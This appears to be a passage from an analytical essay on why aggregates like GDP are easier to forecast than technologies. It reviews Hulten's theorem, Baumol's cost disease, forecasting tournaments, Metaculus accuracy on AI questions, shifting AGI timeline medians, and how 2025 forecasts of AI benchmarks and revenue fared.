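Most of next year's GDP will come from people, buildings and machines that already exist. Almost everyone who will be working in 2036 has already been born. Suppose a country has buildings and machines worth 300 and adds 20 a year. If firms raise their investment by a fifth, which would be a big boom, they add 24 instead, and the stock ends the year only 1.3% larger than it would have been. If cars last 15 years and every new car uses 30% less fuel, the average car on the road uses only about 2% less after the first year.

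Stocks that change slowly, such as buildings and population, limit how far an economic total can move, but how much of them is in use can change quickly. In a recession, factories close and workers lose their jobs even though the buildings and the population are still there. Even then, GDP stays fairly close to last year's level, so slow stocks reduce a forecaster's error without adding any forecasting skill.

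Stocks also can't explain why growth has been so steady over longer periods. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones says that US income per person has grown by about 2.0% a year since 1880. Hardly any of the machines from 1880 are still running. Jones suggests that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI may only be the latest invention to do so.

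If that is right, the smooth growth of US income comes partly from inventions whose timing was mostly unpredictable. Extending the trend assumes that new inventions will keep arriving at about the same pace and with about the same effect. So far that assumption has held up well over a century but less well over a decade or two, as the productivity slowdown after 1973 showed.

### Parts that are too small to matter

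The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, under certain assumptions, the effect of one firm's progress on the whole economy depends only on the firm's size. As Gabaix restates Hulten's theorem,

growth in total productivity = sum over all firms of (firm's sales ÷ GDP) × (firm's productivity growth)

Productivity here means output from a given amount of labor and machinery. If a firm with sales equal to 1% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the whole economy becomes 0.1% more productive. Surprisingly, nobody needs to know who buys the firm's products or what they make with them. (The weights add up to more than 1, because the flour in a loaf counts in the sales of both the mill and the bakery.)

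An unexpected invention in a small industry therefore causes only a tiny error in a forecast of the total. For example, an economist in 1990 who knew nothing about the coming decade's advances in dentistry could still have made a good forecast of GDP.

One problem is that some firms are not small. On average, the sales of the 100 largest US firms equal 29% of GDP. In Gabaix's model, the variation in total productivity equals the variation of a single firm, 12%, multiplied by a measure of concentration:

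concentration = square root of the sum of (firm's sales ÷ GDP)²

For a million equal firms, concentration is 0.1%. In the US in 2008 it was 5.3%, which implies that shocks to individual firms alone make productivity vary by about 0.63% a year. Gabaix multiplies this by 2.6, because firms use more labor and equipment when productivity rises, and finds that GDP varies by 1.7% a year. In a typical country concentration is 22%, and the same calculation gives 6.8%. The 2.6 is an average of three theoretical values ranging from 1.5 to 4.5, so the US figure could be from about 1% to 3%.

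Having more firms steadies GDP much less when a few are very large. Firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is about half as large as the largest, the third-largest a third as large, and so on. Going from a thousand firms to a million would cut the variation in GDP by a factor of 32 if the firms were equal in size, but only by a factor of two under Zipf's law.

Gabaix also tested the idea on US data. For each of the 100 largest firms, he took growth in sales per worker, subtracted the average for large firms, and weighted the result by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The sum explained about a third of the variation in US GDP growth. If a recession hits carmakers harder than food companies, subtracting the average won't fully remove its effect, and some of it will look like trouble at particular firms. The results held up when he adjusted for industry, but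 he presents them as tentative.

The effect is easier to see in smaller countries. Nokia alone added 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000, so anyone forecasting the country's GDP that year needed a view on mobile phones. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to very large firms help explain why small countries, and countries that trade a lot, have less stable economies.

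The other problem is that Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy made of "weak links", meaning tasks that can't easily replace one another, so that the scarcest ones hold back the rest. Take a simple version with two inputs, energy with 5% of spending and everything else with 95%:

output = 1 ÷ (0.05/energy + 0.95/everything else)

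Both inputs start at 1, and so does output. The table compares what happens to output with the estimate from multiplying energy's 5% share by the change in its supply, as Hulten's theorem suggests:

| Energy supply | Share × change | Weak-links formula |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 90% | −4.5% | −31% |
| Falls by 50% | −2.5% | −4.8% |
| Doubles | +5.0% | +2.6% |
| Becomes unlimited | unlimited | +5.3% |

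The share of a small but essential input overstates the gains from having much more of it and understates the damage from losing it. Jones illustrates the limited gains with software, which is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software today would make the country only about 2% richer.

The oil shocks of the 1970s are an example of the second. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimated that allowing for such effects almost triples the shocks' impact on world output. Marginal Revolution's blog post on their research, *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), notes that oil prices rose rapidly before almost all US recessions and seem to matter far more than the size of the oil industry would suggest. A forecaster can therefore safely ignore many small industries, but not those that other industries cannot do without.

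### Regular figures and fixed rules

Agencies publish GDP every quarter under rules that change slowly, so someone who forecasts next quarter's growth gets 40 results to learn from in ten years. Forecasting inventions 20 years ahead may give one or two results in a career, and people may disagree about whether the invention counts.

It is hard to say how much the feedback helps. Economists who have received quarterly results for decades still barely beat a simple formula beyond the current quarter. EIA checks its projections regularly and still kept them too high for years after energy use stopped growing. Forecasters can see from the results that they were wrong, but not whether they were unlucky or had missed a lasting change.

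Quick figures are also provisional. In November 2025, Taiwan's statistics agency raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 7.64% to 8.21% (Taipei Times, 2025). A year later, it revised its figure for the third quarter of 2026 only from 14.36% to 14.39%.

GDP data arrive every quarter, but a ten-year GDP forecast still takes ten years to check, just like a ten-year forecast about fusion power. Technologies can have good data too. Analysts have recorded the price per watt of solar panels for decades, and forecasters can check their predictions against it every year. Of the four features, frequent feedback has the least to do with totals, and it may explain some of the gap between forecasts of GDP and predictions such as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

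### A small part that grows fast

A part that is too small to matter may not stay small. Suppose a new industry makes up 1% of a country's output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. In any year,

total growth = (industry's share × industry's growth) + (everyone else's share × 2%)

In the first year, this is 1% × 100% + 99% × 2%, or about 3.0%. The table also shows what happens if the industry grows by 50% a year instead:

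| Year | Total growth if the industry doubles yearly | Its share at the end of the year | Total growth if the industry grows 50% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 13.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 22.6% | 4.2% |

If a forecaster can't tell whether the industry will grow by 50% or 100% a year, their forecast of total growth is uncertain by only half a percentage point in the first year, but by more than ten points in the fifth. This is because the industry makes up a larger share of the economy by then, so the same uncertainty about its growth has a larger effect on the total.

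Something like this has happened in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's AI chips and servers. In December 2025, the central bank's *Taiwan's Economic Growth Forecasts by Major Institutions* (2025) collected forecasts from 12 banks, research institutes and agencies. Their forecasts for 2025 ranged from 5.94% to 7.40%. The first official estimate, reported by Taipei Times (2026), was 8.63%, higher than all 12 forecasts. Forecasts from the middle of the year were much further off. In July, Academia Sinica (2025), Taiwan's national research academy, had forecast 2.93%.

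The 12 forecasts of Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth made in December 2025 averaged 3.39%, and none was above 4.50%. The statistics agency's own forecast was 3.54%. It raised this to 7.71% in February (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026*, 2026), to 11.05% in August, which would be the fastest pace in nearly four decades (AsiaOne, *AI boom predicted to drive Taiwan's economy to grow fastest*, 2026), and to 13.28% by late November (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). If the November figure proves right, the December average was almost ten percentage points too low.

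Academia Sinica credited both AI and progress in trade negotiations, which had reduced uncertainty about US tariffs. But Taipei Times (2025) reported that demand for AI-related products accounted for almost all of the unexpectedly strong growth in late 2025, while traditional industries stayed weak. US forecasters faced the same AI boom and tariff uncertainty, but they were about right on US growth in 2025. AI hardware matters far more to Taiwan's economy than to America's, so Taiwan's forecasters had to forecast the AI boom correctly to get GDP right.

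### Baumol's cost disease

The example of the new industry assumes that its share of the economy doubles when its output does. Many economists would reject that assumption, because it holds only if the industry's prices don't fall, and products that become much easier to make usually become much cheaper. William Baumol described the consequences, now called Baumol's cost disease, in *Macroeconomics of unbalanced growth* (1967). Schools and hospitals can't raise their output per worker as fast as factories can, but they have to offer competitive wages, so their services become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people don't buy enough extra goods to make up for the falling prices, a growing share of spending goes to the industries with the slowest progress, and total growth slows.

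Falling prices make a large difference in the weak-links formula. Suppose the new industry starts with 1% of spending and doubles its output every year, as before. Each doubling now cuts its relative price by about three-quarters, so spending on its products roughly halves. Total growth is 2.5% in the first year, 2.3% in the second and back to 2.0% by the fifth, so a forecast that ignored the industry would have been very accurate. With constant prices, growth had reached 14.7% by the fifth year.

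The history of computing supports Baumol. Jones observes that people now carry 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. Yet in his chart, information technology has made up only about 3% to 4.5% of US output since 1985, because prices fell so fast. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the growing weight of industries with slow productivity growth reduced overall US productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

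Prices can hold up when demand outstrips supply, as Taiwan's statistics agency says is happening with AI equipment. Taiwan sells that equipment worldwide and can import much of what it doesn't make. The world can't import, so shortages of the things AI can't yet provide should hold back world output more than Taiwan's.

Baumol's reply also depends on slow tasks staying slow. In the theoretical model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the cost disease, and the machines' owners eventually receive all the economy's income. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

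Jones and Tonetti get both outcomes from a single model by changing the speed of automation. If automation continues as it has across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines can do the last tasks that held output back. These dates are rough because they estimated the past speed of automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

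Steady GDP growth depends on which tasks machines will still be unable to do, and for how long. An economist who expects the cost disease to keep growth near 2% is therefore making a prediction about technology, even if the forecast is only for GDP.

### Conditions to check

Premise 2 is therefore partly true. Totals have been forecast well for identifiable reasons, but a forecaster has to check whether those reasons apply to each target. Most of them apply to US nuclear power output, although it comes from a single technology, and some have recently not applied to Taiwan's GDP. Forecasts of a target that meets the conditions below should have small errors at the chosen horizon. They may not be much better than a no-change forecast, because many of the same conditions make that forecast more accurate too.

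1. The errors in the parts are mostly unrelated, or they offset each other. The forecaster can list events that would push most parts in the same direction and ask how likely they are.
2. The quantity depends mainly on things that last longer than the forecast horizon, and people don't suddenly change how much they use them.
3. No part is both large and volatile. Multiplying each part's share by the largest plausible surprise in it gives a rough limit on the damage, as long as the surprise is small.
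4. The rest of the total could carry on without any one of its small parts.
5. Someone publishes the figure regularly under fixed rules, and forecasters have already seen many results at the horizon in question.
6. No part will grow enough to break these conditions before the forecast comes due. An industry with 1% of output that doubles every year, at steady prices, has more than a fifth of it after five years.

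## What forecasting tournaments and Metaculus show

If totals are easier to forecast only under certain conditions, the difference should show up when the same people forecast many subjects under one scoring rule. Forecasting tournaments allow this comparison because the organizers put the same questions to everyone, fix the resolution criteria in advance and score the probabilities. Skilled forecasters have clearly beaten ordinary ones in these tournaments, but they have had trouble beating a no-change forecast or an extended trend, and they have mostly underestimated AI. The tournaments have not yet shown that forecasters do better on economic questions than on technological ones after adjusting for difficulty.

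### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock ran the first large study, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 forecasts between the 1980s and 2003 from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and the economy. Most questions, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, offered three answers, and the experts divided 100% probability among them.

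Tetlock scored the experts against mechanical rules. The crudest rule gave every answer a one-in-three chance. Others based the chances on how often each answer had come true in the past, or assumed that the latest change would continue. Tetlock also compared the experts with statistical models fitted to past data.

The average expert did slightly worse than the rule that gave every answer the same chance. An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than that rule. Suppose the score adds up the squared gaps between probability and outcome over all three answers, so that lower is better. Equal odds always score 0.67. An expert who puts 80% on one answer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, and has to be right 57% of the time to match equal odds. If that expert is right half the time, which is much better than luck, the average score is 0.76, still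 worse than equal odds.

Tetlock's experts were overconfident. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they considered certain did not. Specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields who followed the news. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory, but even they were less accurate than the statistical models. Tetlock found no subject, including economic performance, in which people clearly beat crude extrapolation.

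The experts in Tetlock's study beat chance on questions about the coming year, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance on questions three to five years ahead. He later objected when people summed up his results as experts being no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with about 500 questions on world affairs. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of several competing university teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project was so far ahead after two years that IARPA dropped the other teams.

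At the end of each year, the project put roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called superforecasters, into teams together. Any group chosen for past accuracy will include some people who were lucky, so the important test was how they did the next year. About 70% earned the title again, far more than would be expected by chance.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular participants, so the superforecasters' error was a quarter lower. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than regular participants were about events 100 days away.

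The better-known claim that pooled forecasts beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information is weaker than it sounds. Metaculus's help page repeats the claim and credits Tetlock with showing it. Arb Research, the firm that graded Asimov's predictions, pointed out in 2022 that the two groups had pooled their forecasts differently. Tetlock's project used a formula that gave more weight to its better forecasters, while the analysts traded on an internal prediction market that seems to have had few trades. When Arb compared the analysts' market with a prediction market of the project's volunteers, the two groups did about equally well.

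Most of the questions closed between one month and one year after they opened. They were also narrow, because the organizers needed outcomes that nobody could dispute. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives typical examples of tournament questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession in the next year and whether an incumbent will win an election. The project therefore shows that some people are reliably better at such questions, but not whether they would also be better at predicting the date of an invention 15 years away, since nobody tested them on that.

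### Slow-moving variables over 25 years

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen scored older forecasts with much longer horizons. Experts had made them in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, estimating the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would shift.

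The researchers picked these variables because they seldom change, which they thought gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. Anyone can get a good Brier score on rare events, so they looked at whether specialists beat generalists on the same questions.

Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the forecast horizon on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. Both variables move slowly, but specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because a weapons program takes years and leaves traces they can follow. Borders often move after a sudden collapse, as they did when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up a few years after the 1988 forecasts.

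### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of individual and group forecasting. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

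Of the 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Four of the AI outcomes were well beyond what most participants expected:

| AI outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
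| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. However, all four depended on rapid progress in language models, so a forecaster who expected that progress would have expected all of them. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The four outcomes are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The experts thought it more likely than the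 superforecasters did, but still unlikely.

Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier contest with a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH, and the actual scores were far higher than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities most closely matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

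It might seem to follow that one should ask experts about technology and add some optimism. The tournament's climate questions argue against this:

| Quantity in 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

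Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' forecast for carbon captured from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times the actual amount. The amount of carbon the world captures from the air is technically a total, but it comes from so few plants that a handful of delays can ruin a forecast. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

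Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

The typical individual participant failed to beat either a no-change forecast or one that extended the past trend. The Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and others concerned quantities that moved slowly along their old trends.

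Even accurate forecasters can gain little on questions of the first type. If ten independent disasters each have a 5% chance of happening, someone who answers 5% to all ten can expect a Brier score of 0.0475, and someone who answers 0% can expect 0.05. The first forecaster's skill relative to the second is only 0.05. About 60% of the time, none of the disasters happens and the second forecaster gets a perfect score. With 38 questions on a few subjects, a tie with the no-change forecast is therefore weak evidence that the participants knew nothing, and better evidence that any knowledge they had did little to improve their scores on questions like these.

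The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast.

The organizers also hoped to learn whose long-range views deserve more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and found no correlation between accuracy and estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Participants who expected AI to be dangerous had predicted the near future about as well as those who did not.

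### How Metaculus builds and scores a forecast

Metaculus, unlike a tournament, runs continuously, and it has collected forecasts for about a decade. Members enter a probability, or a range for a number or date, and can change it until the question closes. The community forecast is a median of these entries that gives recent ones more weight. If three members who forecast at about the same time enter 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest answer were 1%. Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question first opens so that the first few answers don't sway other members.

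The site's basic score for a yes-or-no question depends on *p*, the probability a member gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

A forecast of 50% earns 0 points, and certainty about the correct outcome would earn 100. A member who forecasts 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not.

The score is an average over the time the question was open. In an example from Metaculus, a question stays open for five days and the event happens. A member makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27. If an event happens before the scheduled close, the remaining days count as zeros. Without that rule, a member could raise their score by giving high probabilities at the start, when only a "yes" can settle the question, and lowering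 them later.

Until November 2024, the site also published the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to members with good records. The extra weighting made almost no difference overall. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction's Brier score was 0.107 and the community prediction's was 0.108.

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo 2023) found that the community's average Brier score across all questions was 0.126. By Grilo's estimate, a little over a third of questions resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who gave every question that probability would have scored about 0.23. The community's skill against that baseline is roughly 0.46. This is a good record, though most of the questions, like those in the Good Judgment Project, had fairly short horizons.

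### Metaculus on AI

The community's record on AI was much worse. In the site's artificial intelligence category, Grilo found a Brier score of 0.237, slightly worse than the 0.232 one would get by giving every question the category's average chance of a "yes". The gap between AI and everything else was wide at every horizon:

| Time before the question resolved | Brier score, all questions (number) | Brier score, AI questions (number) |
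|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |

Six months or more ahead, the community's forecasts about AI were no better than answering 50% every time. The lower rows cover very few questions, and a different set from the top rows, because only long-lived questions have a forecast from a year before they resolve. Long-lived questions also resolve "yes" a little less often, which makes a good score easier to get and may be why the score for all questions is better at three years than at one.

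Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked at Metaculus, replied that Grilo's AI category was too small a sample. They added three related categories, which gave them 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about a number or date. For the numbers and dates they used a score that averages the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the value be below *x*?". Their baselines were 50% for events and a flat spread over the allowed range for numbers and dates:

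| AI questions | Baseline | Community (skill) | Metaculus Prediction (skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.250 | 0.207 (0.17) | 0.182 (0.27) |
| 88 questions about a number or date | 0.172 | 0.096 (0.44) | 0.103 (0.40) |

So forecasters knew something about AI, but not much about whether particular events would happen. They did better on numbers and dates, which may be partly because the baseline was easy to beat. If a question allows any answer from 0 to 100 and the current value is 20, anyone who knows that value will easily beat a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the range. A no-change forecast would have been a tougher test.

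Mühlbacher and Scoblic also argue that AI questions are harder than most. Someone who knows that an event has a chance *p* of happening can expect a Brier score of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is above 0.207 whenever *p* is between about 30% and 70%. They simulated the outcomes of the 64 events many times, assuming that each event had exactly the chance the community gave it on average. Even with perfect calibration, the community would have scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The actual score is therefore consistent with a well-calibrated crowd facing uncertain questions.

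This is fair evidence that the crowd was honest about its uncertainty, but it doesn't show that nobody could have known more. A person who gives every question the average chance of a "yes" is also perfectly calibrated. The Metaculus Prediction scored better than the median using the same members' forecasts, 0.182 against 0.207 in this sample and 0.168 against 0.237 in Grilo's. Some members evidently knew more about AI than the median reflected, even though the same weighting gained almost nothing across the whole site.

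### Economic questions against technological ones

Grilo found that accuracy on Metaculus varied widely by category, with average Brier scores ranging from about 0.04 to 0.30 (lower is better), leaving out the most extreme 5% on each side. But a category can score well because its forecasters are good or because its questions are easy.

Metaculus's peer score allows for difficulty by comparing each member with everyone else on the same question. It can't show whether economic totals are easier to forecast than technologies, because the peer scores on any question add up to zero, so members as a group score the same on unemployment as on robots. To find out, one would need to compare forecasts on each question with a no-change forecast or a trend, then average the results by subject.

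The closest thing to a real comparison is a tournament about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes. They fell into four groups, and the forecasts missed in different directions:

| Subject | Examples | Outcome compared with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | best scores on language and image tests | faster progress than forecast |
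| Computing power | the speed of top chips per dollar | slower |
| Publications | number of new papers in a field | slower |
| Economic indicators | market value of technology companies | slightly slower, possibly by chance |

Forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do and overestimated computing power and research output. Across all 69 questions, these errors offset one another, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. A reader who saw only the pooled result would wrongly conclude that forecasters had judged the pace of AI about right.

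The economic forecasts had no clear bias, which mildly supports premise 1. But unbiased forecasts can still miss widely in both directions, and economic indicators were among the biggest surprises, along with computing power and benchmarks. These indicators were also unlike GDP. A company's market value can halve in a year and depends on a single firm, so it doesn't meet most of the conditions that make totals easy to forecast.

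The tournament's forecasts were only a little better than a uniform distribution. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic score where a uniform distribution scores 0, compared with an average of 2.17 for all of the site's questions about numbers and dates. Accuracy did not differ measurably between questions less than a year ahead and those about two years ahead. When forecasters overestimated, they tended to do so by a wide margin. Outcomes were more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th percentiles, whereas a well-calibrated forecaster would see four times as many between the 10th and 50th.

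Open Philanthropy's own analyst gives two cautions. Some of the measures had little to do with AI, such as the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they cover a calmer period than the present.

Questions built from regular data do seem easier for machines. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on such questions in ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability, in May 2026, and about two months later one of them first edged ahead on questions that often concern one-off events. But many of the data questions concern the weather, share prices or conflicts, so this too compares regular series with events, not economics with technology.

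A better test is due in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. These cover the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, the share of people in rich countries who are in the labor force, and the cost of hydrogen, among other things. The same people forecast all of them on the same dates, and each quantity has a past value that can serve as a no-change baseline.

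### The moving date of general AI

Metaculus's most quoted AI forecasts answer two questions about when someone will announce a general AI system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes what each requires. For the weaker version, one system has to do several things that an educated person could do, such as solving the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from an image and exploring all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the stronger version, the system also has to pass a two-hour test in which a skilled judge tries to expose it as a machine, and it needs a robotic body that can assemble a car from instructions.

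The community's median dates have moved a long way:

| Time of forecast | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away | 2050 |
| 2022 | mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| By December 2024 | 2031 | December 2026 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |
| November 2026 | April 2030 | |

The figures for 2022 and 2023, and the first one for weakly general AI, come from The Decoder. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the dates for general AI as of 2020 and December 2024, and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives the date for weakly general AI as of the end of 2024. Anthony's (2020) question page listed June 2033 in late October 2025. The two dates from July 2026 come from a list of questions on Metaculus, and the latest is from Metaculus' *When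 will the first general AI system be devised*.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for general AI on Metaculus fell from about 35 years to less than nine, with no change in the definition. According to The Decoder, advances in language models were the likely reason. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the nine AI experts' was 2046. The tournament defined advanced AI differently from Metaculus, but the superforecasters' 90% range, 2035 to 2120, began later than the date Metaculus was forecasting a few months afterwards.

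Since 2023 the median has stayed between 2030 and 2033, moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. FutureSearch, which tracks published forecasts, reports that several well-known forecasters moved in the same directions, and that everyone in its collection who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The community's uncertainty is much larger than these shifts. In July 2026, the middle half of its forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

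Nobody can score the forecasts for general AI yet. For the weaker version, the 2023 median of January 2026 has passed without the question resolving. This is little evidence of how accurate the crowd is, because the crowd gave the event a 50% chance of happening after the median date. Between 2023 and July 2026, a little over three years, the median for the weaker version moved about 20 months later, so the forecast wait shrank by roughly half the time that passed.

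The resolution criteria also make these dates hard to interpret. A single system has to meet every requirement, so the date depends on whichever ability comes last. If a system had a 50% chance of acquiring each of four independent abilities by 2030, it would have about a 6% chance of acquiring them all. 80,000 Hours calls the stronger definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. Even if the forecast date is right, an AI system could transform office work years before the question resolves.

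Grilo also found that the community was less accurate on yes-or-no Metaculus questions where it had revised its forecasts more, with a modest correlation of 0.26. People may revise more often when a question is hard or when surprising news arrives, so the revisions themselves need not make forecasts worse. But a forecast that has moved by 25 years in a single year calls for caution, because the community has usually done worse on heavily revised questions.

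## Forecasts about AI that came due in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when general AI will arrive, but many narrower forecasts about AI have come due since the end of 2024. They provide the first real test of premise 3, that some AI targets share the features that make totals easy to forecast. In one survey, respondents predicted most benchmark scores closely a year ahead but expected only about half the revenue AI companies went on to earn. Forecasts of when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem were wrong by decades.

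### A survey for the end of 2025

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI found that most had come through posts on X and a newsletter. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from representative of experts.

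Their median forecasts came out as follows:

| Target | Value at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error (% of outcome) | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 3% | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 24% | 0.57 |
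| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 17% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% | 0.40 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 220% | −4.6 |

(Annualized revenue is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The $6.4 billion covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.)

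The revenue figure is a sum of money, like GDP, yet forecasters missed it by a larger percentage than any of the five technical scores. This comparison slightly favors the benchmarks, because four of them have a maximum score of 100%. A forecast of 62% on Cybench could have been at most 38 points too low, but a revenue forecast could have been too low by any amount. The ranking by skill is more mixed. Forecasters had less skill on SWE-bench Verified than on revenue, because the best score was already so high that a no-change forecast would have missed by only nine points.

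The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement mostly gave forecasts that were far too low, and people who answered afterward gave forecasts that were slightly too high, so the errors offset each other in the overall median. The 24% figure was also doubtful, because it came from OpenAI's own test and Epoch measured o3 at closer to 19%.

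Other outcomes also depended on how people ran the tests. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. It was achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and nobody had tested two newer rivals that might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. These benchmarks were less fixed than official statistics usually are.

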